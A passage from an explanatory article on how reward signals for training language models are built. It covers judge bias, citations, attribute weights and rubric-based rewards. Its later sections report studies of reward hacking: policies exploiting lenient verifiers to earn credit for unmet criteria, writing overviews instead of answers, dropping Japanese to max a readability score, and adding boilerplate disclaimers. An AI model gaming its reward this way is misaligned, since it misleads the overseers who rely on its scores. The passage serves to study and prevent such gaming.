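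Judges also differ in how harshly they score. The twelve judges that Sunkavalli tested had similar correlations with human essay scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Replacing one judge with its next version lowered scores by 133 points. A constant difference cancels out when the same judge scores both responses in a pair, but it matters when a developer combines scores from different judges or sets a minimum score, such as one for safety.

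### Citations and being well sourced

People may reasonably want an answer to be well sourced, meaning that reliable sources support its claims. The number of citations is a surface marker for this, and readers can count citations without opening any.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from models that search the web. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than an otherwise equal answer had about a 55% chance of winning. For around 800 conversations, they had a language model read the cited pages and judge whether each one supported the claim it was cited for, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting and irrelevant citations were each associated with about a 57% chance of winning (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

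These are correlations, and answers with more irrelevant citations may be better in other ways. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Each answer was up to three sentences long and had no links, one link or five. Participants trusted answers with links more, even when the links were random ones taken from other people's questions, although they trusted answers with relevant links more than those with random ones. They did not trust answers with five links more than answers with one.

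Participants checked the links in just under 10% of the answers that had them. They trusted these answers less than the ones they didn't check, perhaps because doubtful people are more likely to check.

Researchers with access to the cited sources seem to judge differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, holding length and the amount of distinct content fixed. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8 points. A second dataset of 169 comparisons showed the same pattern, and its raters also penalized mismatches between an answer's citations and its reference list by 10.1 points per standard deviation.

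Expertise, access to the sources, or the type of question could each explain the difference from Search Arena. If access is the reason, citation count is mainly a problem when raters can't or don't check the sources.

The four judges that Hou and colleagues tested could not open the sources and did not clearly penalize mismatches, but they did react to how the references looked. Wrong years or scrambled words in the references' titles reduced the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the links between references, which would send readers to the wrong pages, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points.

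### Making the scores more independent

Better-qualified raters help. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions. Crowdworkers, 20 experts with master's degrees, and two language models then compared the answers. Wu and Aji summarized the results as Elo ratings, which are used in chess and can be converted into chances of winning. The table shows how often each group would prefer a correct answer to a 100-word answer with several major factual errors.

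| Rater | Correct answer has 100 words | Correct answer has 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 59% | 42% |
| Experts | 83% | 69% |
| Claude-1 | 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 79% |

Crowdworkers tended to prefer the long answer full of errors to the short correct one. Experts usually chose the correct answer, but they too were less likely to choose it when it was short. The experts took about two minutes per comparison, so judging all 5,280 would have taken about 176 hours. Because of the cost, Wu and Aji gave them only 200.

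Checking claims before scoring addresses the problem more directly, but telling people to check is not enough. Hosking and colleagues told workers to use Google or Wikipedia, and paid them £0.60 to mark the errors in a pair of responses. Median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes, which leaves little time to look anything up. It would be more reliable to have someone list the claims in a response and check each one before giving a score. Miroyan and colleagues automated something similar for citations, but ran it on only about 800 of their 24,000 conversations, partly because of the expense. None of these studies randomly assigned some raters to check claims first, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

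Another option is to use a separate rater for each attribute, since one question on a form can change the answer to the next. Hosking and colleagues found that workers' overall ratings followed errors more closely when the workers had just marked those errors themselves. The researchers paid £0.30 a pair for an overall rating. At that price, asking seven people about one error each would cost £2.10, compared with £0.60 for one person marking all seven.

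The equivalent for a language model is a separate request for each criterion, which is the default in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). When Sunkavalli tried this on five essay criteria with six inexpensive judges, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, but each essay took five requests instead of one. In the 2025 Arena-Hard study, Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of models the same. Both results can be true because a ranking averages over hundreds of answers, while a reward model has to learn from each one.

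Asking people to rate each attribute separately may achieve little on its own. When Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 became better at judging accuracy, but crowdworkers did not clearly improve. A worker who doesn't check facts has no more information about accuracy when rating it separately.

Developers can also match pairs on tone by rewriting both responses in the same neutral voice before anyone rates them, so raters can't favor one for sounding more confident. The evidence for this is indirect. Hosking and colleagues found that varying the tone changed which errors raters marked, but they did not test whether matching it makes the marks more accurate. Rewriting can also change the content, as the extra refusals under the cautious instruction showed, so someone has to check that each rewrite makes the same claims as the original. Developers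 who want to know which tone people like need other ratings, because matched pairs don't measure that.

With any method, a developer can mix in a few test responses with known faults. An accurate answer to the wrong question should lose points for relevance but not for factuality. A confident, well-written answer with one altered fact should lose points only for factuality. An ordinary attention check is not enough, because the crowdworkers who marked distractors as less factual had passed one, correctly rating the distractor below the response beside it more than 97% of the time.

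## Choosing how attributes enter the reward

Training needs a single reward for each response, so a developer who has collected judgments about attributes still has to turn them into one number. There are four main ways to do this:

- **Overall comparisons.** Raters say only which response is better, so attributes play no explicit part.
- **Feature comparisons.** Raters also say which response is better on each feature, or which features decided their choice.
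- **Attribute scores.** A model predicts a score for each attribute, and the developer adds the scores up using chosen weights.
- **Written criteria.** Someone lists what a good response must do, and a language model checks each item.

### The case for overall comparisons

An overall verdict can reflect anything the rater noticed, including qualities that nobody thought to name. It also spares the developer from choosing weights.

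*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the approaches on the same responses. Annotators scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They also said which of two responses was better, by how much and why. The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, trained reward models on each kind of judgment and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better.

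| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Scores for all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 |
| Overall comparisons, counting strong preferences more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then overall comparisons | 93.7 |

Adding four attributes to helpfulness brought no improvement. The comparisons also captured differences that were missing from the scores: annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

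But RewardBench measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses, and a policy in training will write new ones. In the control tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons predicted new comparisons about as well as the ones they had learned from, but policies trained on those rewards did badly on the true reward. The learned rewards still ranked these policies above policies trained on the true reward.

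### Asking which features mattered

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, try to recover what an overall comparison leaves out. If someone prefers a round green mushroom to a flat brown one, the choice doesn't show whether color or shape mattered. Their method assumes that the total reward is a weighted sum of rewards for known features. Raters choose between two mushrooms, then between the two colors, the two shapes and so on. Training minimizes

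loss = (1 − β) × example loss + β × feature loss

Both parts are Bradley-Terry losses. The example loss compares the total rewards of the two mushrooms, and the feature loss compares the rewards for one feature at a time and adds up the results. Here β is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At β = 0, only the overall choice counts. The researchers got their best results at 0.5.

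Raters describe the features that mattered to their choice, and the method also treats the features they don't mention as irrelevant. The method then makes new training pairs by swapping the values of the unmentioned features and keeping the same winner.

Suppose mushroom A has poison level 0 and size 1, while B has poison level 10 and size 2. A rater picks A because it is less poisonous. The method swaps the sizes and adds a pair in which a mushroom with poison level 0 and size 2 beats one with poison level 10 and size 1. k unmentioned features allow up to 2^k − 1 such swaps, so five features can turn one comparison into 32.

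Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear in the pair, which is more cautious than assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters at any value.

They ran three experiments, and measured how much probability each learned reward gave to the option that was truly best:

- **Simulated mushroom choices.** Mushrooms had six features, of which one, three or all six affected the true reward. Combining feature comparisons with swaps learned an accurate reward from the fewest examples, and overall comparisons alone did worst. The gap was widest when few features mattered.
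- **Flight booking.** Flights had eight features, including price and number of stops. The researchers took 20 reward functions that people had described in their own words for an earlier study, and GPT-4 identified the features each description mentioned. The combined method again beat overall comparisons.
- **A study with 36 people.** Each of three groups of 12 answered one type of question about mushrooms. The rewards learned from their answers showed the same pattern as the simulation.

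In the last experiment, people who compared every feature found the task harder and took longer than people who made only overall choices. Oddly, the group that also described the important features showed no significant increase in effort, though with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed one.

Participants learned to read a reward function and then applied one they were given, so they were not expressing their own tastes. The study shows that people can report reasons they already know, which is easier than working out why they liked an answer. All three experiments used linear rewards and features known in advance, and none trained a language model against the resulting reward.

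### A worked example with text

This example applies the method's rules to text. It is reasoning from the method, not a published result.

A rater prefers an accurate 300-word answer to an inaccurate 120-word one. Suppose the reward is

a × accuracy + b × length

where accuracy is 1 or 0 and length is in hundreds of words. The preferred answer leads by a + 1.8b. A reward with a = 2 and b = 0 gives it a two-point lead, but so does one with a = 0.2 and b = 1. Both have a loss of 0.13, so the comparison cannot separate a reward for accuracy from one that mostly pays for length.

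If the rater's reason is "accurate", length is an unmentioned feature, so the method swaps it between the two answers. In the new pair, an accurate 120-word answer beats an inaccurate 300-word one, and its lead is a − 1.8b. The accuracy reward still gives the winner a two-point lead, but the length reward puts it 1.6 points behind, for a loss of 1.78. Length no longer predicts preference across the two pairs, and for any given a, the average loss is lowest when b is zero. This is because the loss curve bends upward, so reducing the lead on one pair adds more loss than an equal increase on the other removes.

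Now suppose the rater's reason is "detailed", and the system measures detail by length. Accuracy is now the unmentioned feature, so the method swaps it instead of length. In the new pair, an inaccurate 300-word answer beats an accurate 120-word one, and the longer answer's lead is 1.8b − a. By the same argument, the two pairs together push a to zero. The rater made the same choice in both cases, but this time the learned reward increases with length and does not depend on accuracy.

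A better measure of detail, such as the number of correct and relevant facts, would avoid this problem, but counting those facts is much harder than counting words.

Raters who don't mention length may also still care about it. In PRISM, length had the largest weight in people's ratings, but their stated reasons barely tracked it, so the method would often treat length as irrelevant. That is useful if raters would rather not be swayed by length, but a mistake if they wanted a fuller answer and didn't say so.

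Peng and colleagues warn that swapping features may be difficult in text. Cutting an answer from 300 words to 120 can remove facts along with padding, so the shorter version may deserve a different judgment.

### Using reasons without a list of features

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) does not use the fixed list. Its simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube is always the same color, so a reward model can succeed by learning the color. The researchers then test the model with the colors swapped.

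Each comparison comes with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward model also represents the robot's behavior as a vector, and splits it into a part in the direction of the reason and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the preference. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both options.

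The table shows how often the reward models ranked color-swapped pairs correctly in the picking task, using camera images.

| Method | Trained on two tasks | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overall comparisons | 17% | 53% |
| Adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method | 29% | 81% |
| Splitting by reason | 71% | 96% |

On pairs with the original colors, the model trained on overall comparisons scored 87% in both settings, so ordinary test data would not have revealed the problem. The adaptation replaces known features with the reason's vector. The researchers call its benefit modest, but it recovers much of the loss in the four-task column. Policies trained on the split rewards also generally succeeded more often. In a version without images, a model given reasons for only a quarter of the pairs reached 78% accuracy in the picking task, compared with 54% for a model trained on that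 task's comparisons alone.

This is good evidence that true reasons help a reward model choose between explanations. But Hwang and colleagues generated the reasons from the known reward, so nobody misreported why they chose something.

Annotators' reasons helped less when a model had to imitate them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained one model to write an annotator's explanation before its verdict and another to give only the verdict. The model that wrote explanations scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and the verdict-only model scored 90.0. The dataset had only about 6,600 tasks, and training a model to write plausible explanations differs from using reasons to rule out other features.

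### A separate score for each attribute

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best early evidence that specific judgments carry more information. The researchers had a small model answer questions using supplied passages. Annotators marked where an answer was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, where it was false or unverifiable, and what it left out. The researchers then trained a separate reward model on each of these three kinds of error.

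The completeness model correctly predicted which of two answers was more complete 70.9% of the time, while a reward model trained on overall preferences predicted those preferences only 57.2% of the time. Annotators agreed more about particular errors than about which answer was better, and both tasks took around six minutes per question. The policy trained on the three separate rewards made fewer errors of each kind than the policy trained on overall preferences. Its advantage in overall quality was smaller, with annotators preferring its answers in 30.5% of cases, preferring the other policy's in 24.5%, and calling the rest ties.

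Relevance and completeness had opposite effects on answer length. The relevance model gave +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, which discouraged digressions. The completeness model scored the whole answer and encouraged the policy to include more. Changing only the weight on relevance produced three different styles of answer.

| Weight on relevance | Average length | Sentence parts scored as relevant | Sentences scored as factual |
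|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 64% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 110 | 43% | 86% |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. On a second set of questions, average length rose from 102 to 179 and the completeness score nearly tripled.

A small change in the relevance weight can determine whether adding an irrelevant sentence raises the reward. The factuality model gave +1 or −1 to each sentence, with a weight of 0.5. Before counting completeness, a true but irrelevant sentence with two parts gets 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1 at a relevance weight of 0.3, but +0.1 at a weight of 0.2.

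The relevance model was also correct on only 69.6% of sentence parts. In a sample of its mistakes, all the disputed text was background information, where useful detail is hardest to tell from padding. Relevance should have restrained length, but it was least reliable on the text that most needed that restraint.

### Scoring length as an attribute

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets treat verbosity as an attribute in its own right. *HelpSteer* (2023) had annotators score responses individually, partly because this takes less work than comparing them. Ten responses need ten sets of scores but make 45 possible pairs. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, argue that a model that has to predict verbosity separately can learn to distinguish it from quality. For reinforcement learning, they combined the predicted scores as

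0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The formula gave verbosity and complexity no weight. Annotators' verbosity scores correlated at only 0.06 with their helpfulness scores, so training on the data would do little to make a reward model favor length. Correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.94, so the formula nearly counts one judgment twice.

Training with this reward lowered the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models choose true answers over common misconceptions, from 60% to 56%, even though the length of its answers barely changed (from 1,514 characters to 1,497). The researchers suspect the score fell because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions.

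The policy in *HelpSteer2-Preference* learned from a reward model whose final training used overall comparisons, and the policy's answers grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. Its score on a benchmark that adjusts for length also rose, from 38 to 58, so the extra text was probably not all padding. The two projects used different starting models and training algorithms, so their results don't show whether using comparisons instead of attribute scores caused the difference in length.

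Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, predict 19 attributes and let the weights depend on the prompt. Safety can count heavily when someone asks about a dangerous chemical and very little when they ask for help with algebra. The weights cannot be negative, which caused a difficulty. Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, so any mixture of them would tend to do so too. The researchers therefore adjusted each score:

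adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

They chose λ separately for each attribute so that the adjusted score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Rank correlation gives no simple formula for λ, but the idea is the same as with ordinary correlation, where λ is the covariance of the attribute and verbosity scores divided by the variance of verbosity. In that case, if both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, λ is 0.6.

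The complete model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a standard reward model of the same size. But the adjustment makes the correlation with length zero only on the reference dataset, and a trained policy can write quite different answers. The adjustment also removes points that longer answers earned for their additional content.

### Which marker the weights reward

Suppose a surface marker changes several attribute scores without changing real quality. Its effect on the reward is

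payoff = sum over attributes of (weight × change in that attribute's score)

A hypothetical reward is based on four attributes. A hundred words of padding raise "informative" by 0.5 and lower "concise" by 0.6. A confident tone raises "factual" by 0.3 and lowers "careful" by 0.2. A disclaimer raises "careful" by 0.3 and lowers "concise" by 0.1. These numbers are invented, but the tone effect resembles Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers overlooked errors in authoritative answers. The table shows how much each marker changes the total reward when every attribute has a weight of 1, and when one weight is doubled.

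| Weights | Padding | Confident tone | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| "Informative" doubled | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| "Factual" doubled | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| "Careful" doubled | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| "Concise" doubled | −0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

At least one marker raises the reward in every row. A developer who cares most about facts ends up rewarding confidence most, because factuality is the score that confidence inflates.

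Some weights would stop all three markers from raising the reward, such as 5 for "informative", 1 for "factual", 1.5 for "careful" and 4.5 for "concise". But factuality would then count least, which few developers would want. Improving the factuality score, for example by checking claims first, is better than giving it less weight.

### Why the chosen weights may not hold in training

An attribute's influence also depends on how much its score varies. If every response gets nearly the same coherence score, coherence can do little to separate good responses from bad ones, whatever its weight. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, the standard deviation was 1.27 for correctness and 0.65 for coherence. Multiplying these by the weights gives 1.02 and 0.29, so coherence had a bit over a quarter of the influence of correctness, although its weight was more than half that of correctness.

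*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when developers add up rewards with different spreads, the reward that varies most can dominate the training signal. The paper studies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt and learns from how far each response's reward is above or below the group's average. If the rewards being added are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the training signal is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

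In one experiment, researchers trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. One model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped writing Japanese, and one reply in plain English scored 0.99 for readability. A language-model judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time.

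Ichihara and colleagues fixed this by dividing each reward by its own spread before adding them up. This gives each reward a similar influence, which a developer can adjust with weights. With this change, the judge preferred the trained model 69% of the time. But when all the responses are about equally good on an attribute, dividing by the spread can magnify small differences that may be mostly noise.

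Even giving rewards equal spreads may not be enough if one is much easier to raise. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve math problems correctly within a length limit, and report that a model often optimizes for the easier goal regardless of how the two rewards are weighted. This is a serious problem for attributes with surface markers, since adding a list is usually easier than getting a fact right.

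Their remedy is to give the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. An answer might earn points for concision only if its accuracy score is high enough, so a wrong answer gets nothing for being short. In their experiments, this protected the more important goal better than giving it a larger weight. But it also makes the accuracy score more important, because if a confident tone can push that score over the threshold, it also earns the points that depend on that score.

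### Whether attribute scores resist exploitation

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that it is harder for a policy to exploit several attributes at once, because a trick that raises one score may lower another. They tested this on prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data, and used a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality.

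Combining a separate attribute model with an overall reward model helped in reinforcement learning, but did worse than the overall model alone in best-of-N sampling. High-quality attribute ratings are scarce, and the weak attribute model lowered the combined score. Training one model on both kinds of data worked best in both settings. When a method separated only length from quality, true quality fell during reinforcement learning, so the policies exploited more than length.

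After this joint training, the overall score alone worked about as well as an average of the overall and attribute scores. Attributes can therefore improve what a reward model learns even if the developer never adds their scores to the reward, so the developer doesn't have to choose weights. The experiments used a policy with two billion parameters, and the larger reward model may have had some of the same biases as the smaller ones.

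In an earlier study, *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) had a language model score named features, then used logistic regression to learn from people's choices how much each feature should count. The resulting rewards also withstood over-optimization better than standard ones. The drawback of learning weights this way is that if people favor long answers, the regression will give more weight to whichever feature tracks length.

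### From attributes to written criteria

"Accurate" can mean something different in every response, so a natural next step is a narrower question. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with paragraphs of feedback that people had written about individual responses. A language model turned each paragraph into named principles with yes-or-no answers, such as "accuracy of information: yes". The researchers kept only the principles on which annotators agreed, which reduced the set from 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. They then trained a reward model to judge whether a response satisfies a given principle, with log P(yes) − log P(no) as the reward.

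They tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy setting, and the incorrect answer has it in the hard setting.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on overall comparisons | 89.2 | 64.2 |
| Trained on one principle, helpfulness | 85.3 | 72.2 |
| Trained on many principles, tested using only accuracy | 85.3 | 79.6 |
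| Trained on many principles, tested using the most suitable one | 85.5 | 80.5 |

The models trained on principles did much better when style favored the wrong answer and slightly worse when it favored the right one, as expected if they relied less on style. The last two rows show the same model, but in the last row the researchers chose a principle to suit each category of question. This choice explains little of the gain on hard pairs, because most of that gain already appears in the row above. These results strongly support naming attributes, since all three models learned from similar prompts and responses.

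The benefit also appeared when training a policy. On Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult prompts with responses scored by a language model, training with the principles raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the overall reward model raised it to 47.5.

A rubric goes further by listing weighted criteria, which can be specific to one prompt. For the egg question, it might give five points for a time between ten and twelve minutes, two for saying when to start the timer, and one for staying under 80 words. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the share of available points it earns. The best criteria leave little room for judging by appearance, because a rambling response that never gives the time cannot earn the five points. But someone has to write the criteria, and one such as "explains the method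 thoroughly" could end up rewarding length again.

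## Training on written criteria

Besides the things that a good response should do, a rubric can list faults, which have negative weights. The verifier answers yes or no to each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the answers into a reward with this formula:

reward = (weight of good criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

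The sum uses each weight without its minus sign, so the reward is always between 0 and 1. Suppose the egg rubric also lists a fault, making a false claim about food safety, with a weight of −2. A 60-word answer that gives the right time but doesn't mention the timer earns 5 points for the time, 1 for its length and 2 for making no false claim. That is 8 of the 10 available points, a reward of 0.8. A 150-word answer that gives the right time, mentions the timer and adds a false warning earns 5 points for the time and 2 for the timer, a reward of 0.7.

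Training then works as it does with any other reward, usually through GRPO. The policy's prompt normally doesn't include the rubric. Training on math problems with known answers is a special case in which the only criterion is that the final answer matches.

### The case for rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion parameters on about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same for science. A stronger language model wrote a rubric for each question, using a reference answer. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood, the most heavily weighted criteria required the correct formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours.

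The researchers compared this with a simpler reward, in which a judge scored each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A model trained with their best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In that method, the judge read the rubric but gave one overall score, which worked somewhat better than adding up separate verdicts on each criterion.

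A smaller experiment, which trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on others, shows where the gain came from.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
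| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added almost eight points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another four. Rubrics written by a model from reference answers did about as well as rubrics written by people.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic list for every question, with criteria such as "response is concise" and "response contains correct information", but it did worse than rubrics written for individual questions. The generic criteria closely resemble the attributes people name in surveys, so the result suggests that an attribute is much more useful once someone has worked out what it requires in a particular answer.

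GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may partly have learned to produce answers that this model scores highly. The gain was smaller on the multiple-choice questions, which avoid this problem because they have known answers.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, applied a similar idea to 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. For each instruction, a language model looked at responses of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail, and turned the list into yes-or-no questions. A judge scored each response on every question from 0 to 100, and short programs checked things such as whether the response contained a certain word. The researchers used the weighted average of the scores to pick the better of two responses, then trained a model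 directly on these pairs.

The table compares the original model with the same model after training on checklists or on the scores of Skywork, a leading reward model. The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two test general conversation.

| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
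| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

Checklists were the only signal in the study that improved all five scores. But the reward model did better on general conversation and led on AlpacaEval by 41.5 to 37.1 even after an adjustment for length, so the paper's title is too strong. Checklists worked best when the instruction stated most of what a good response needed.

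Rubrics can also complement rewards for checkable answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that based rewards on answer checks for problems with definite answers and on rubrics for open-ended questions. Training with both outperformed training with either alone.

Viswanathan and colleagues saw signs of reward hacking. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, perhaps because an overview can touch on every item in a checklist. They then added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and suit the context in tone.

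### When the verifier is too lenient

A policy can exploit a rubric by learning to earn credit for criteria it hasn't met, or by meeting the criteria while getting worse in ways they don't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate these two problems.

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions and, in separate runs, on science questions. In each run, one of two verifiers graded the model's responses against rubrics. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, is cheap and popular for this kind of training. The stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, costs much more to run. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses on the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

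Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92% in both subjects. Most of the weak verifier's mistakes were giving credit when it shouldn't have. In medicine, it wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked which criteria the verifier had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a criterion that only two members reject doesn't count as exploited.

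| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Some of these errors would occur without any exploitation. Suppose a response truly meets 25 of 100 criteria, about what the original model managed in medicine. At the error rates above, the weak verifier would miss 7 of those and wrongly credit 10 others, so 10 of its 28 credits, or 36%, would be wrong. The same calculation for the strong verifier gives 5 of 27, or 19%. The strong verifier's exploitation rate is roughly what its ordinary mistakes would produce. The weak verifier's rate also started near what ordinary mistakes would produce, but then rose by 26 points, which is much better evidence that the policy was learning to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

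HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak verifier, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the reward from the weak verifier kept rising. With the strong verifier, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to it. Exploitation rose similarly under the weak verifier in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

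Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake:

- **Partly met (36%).** The criterion had several parts, and the response met only some of them.
- **Implied (35%).** The verifier gave credit for something that the response never said.
- **Too loosely matched (29%).** The response made a related but different claim, or only mentioned the right topic.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Clearer criteria might therefore help with any verifier. For example, a verifier can mark "Gives the time and says when to start the timer" as met when the response does only one of the two, and splitting it into two criteria avoids this.

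The panel can be wrong too. When the researchers compared its members with medical and science experts on separate responses, the members' agreement scores were between 79 and 81 out of 100. The strong verifier scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and just under 75 in science. By this measure, the panel was no more accurate than the strong verifier, so when the two disagree, it's unclear which is right.

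### When the rubric is incomplete

A more accurate verifier doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier against the original model on 500 prompts. Three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without them.

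The judges working without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. It covered more, but the judges thought it was worse in every other way.

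Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics. They found that 90.2% of the weight was on presence criteria, which reward a response for containing something, and 8.6% was on absence criteria, which require the response to be free of errors or other faults. The next table shows how often the model met each kind before and after training.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before | After |
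|---|---|---|---|
| Particular facts, items or topics | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Clear style or formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Avoiding a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

This imbalance is understandable because an author can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

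The model improved most on criteria requiring disclaimers, which it met more than twice as often after training, but its safety rating fell slightly. The judges were told to count appropriate caveats in favor of safety, so useful disclaimers could have raised the rating. A sentence such as "consult a healthcare provider before taking any action" can satisfy such a criterion on almost any medical question, whether or not the rest of the answer is safe. Under a rubric like this, a boilerplate disclaimer is a surface marker of safety. PRISM participants gave caution phrases almost no weight, but a rubric author who asks for a disclaimer rewards the model for using them.

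Hiding the rubric from the policy may encourage such habits. When the researchers showed the original model the medical criteria, the panel gave it a reward of 0.75. Without the criteria it earned 0.25, and training with the weak verifier never raised this above 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria when it could see them. Training may therefore partly teach it to guess what rubrics usually contain, and rubrics for medical questions are likely to reward a disclaimer.

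### How strong the evidence is

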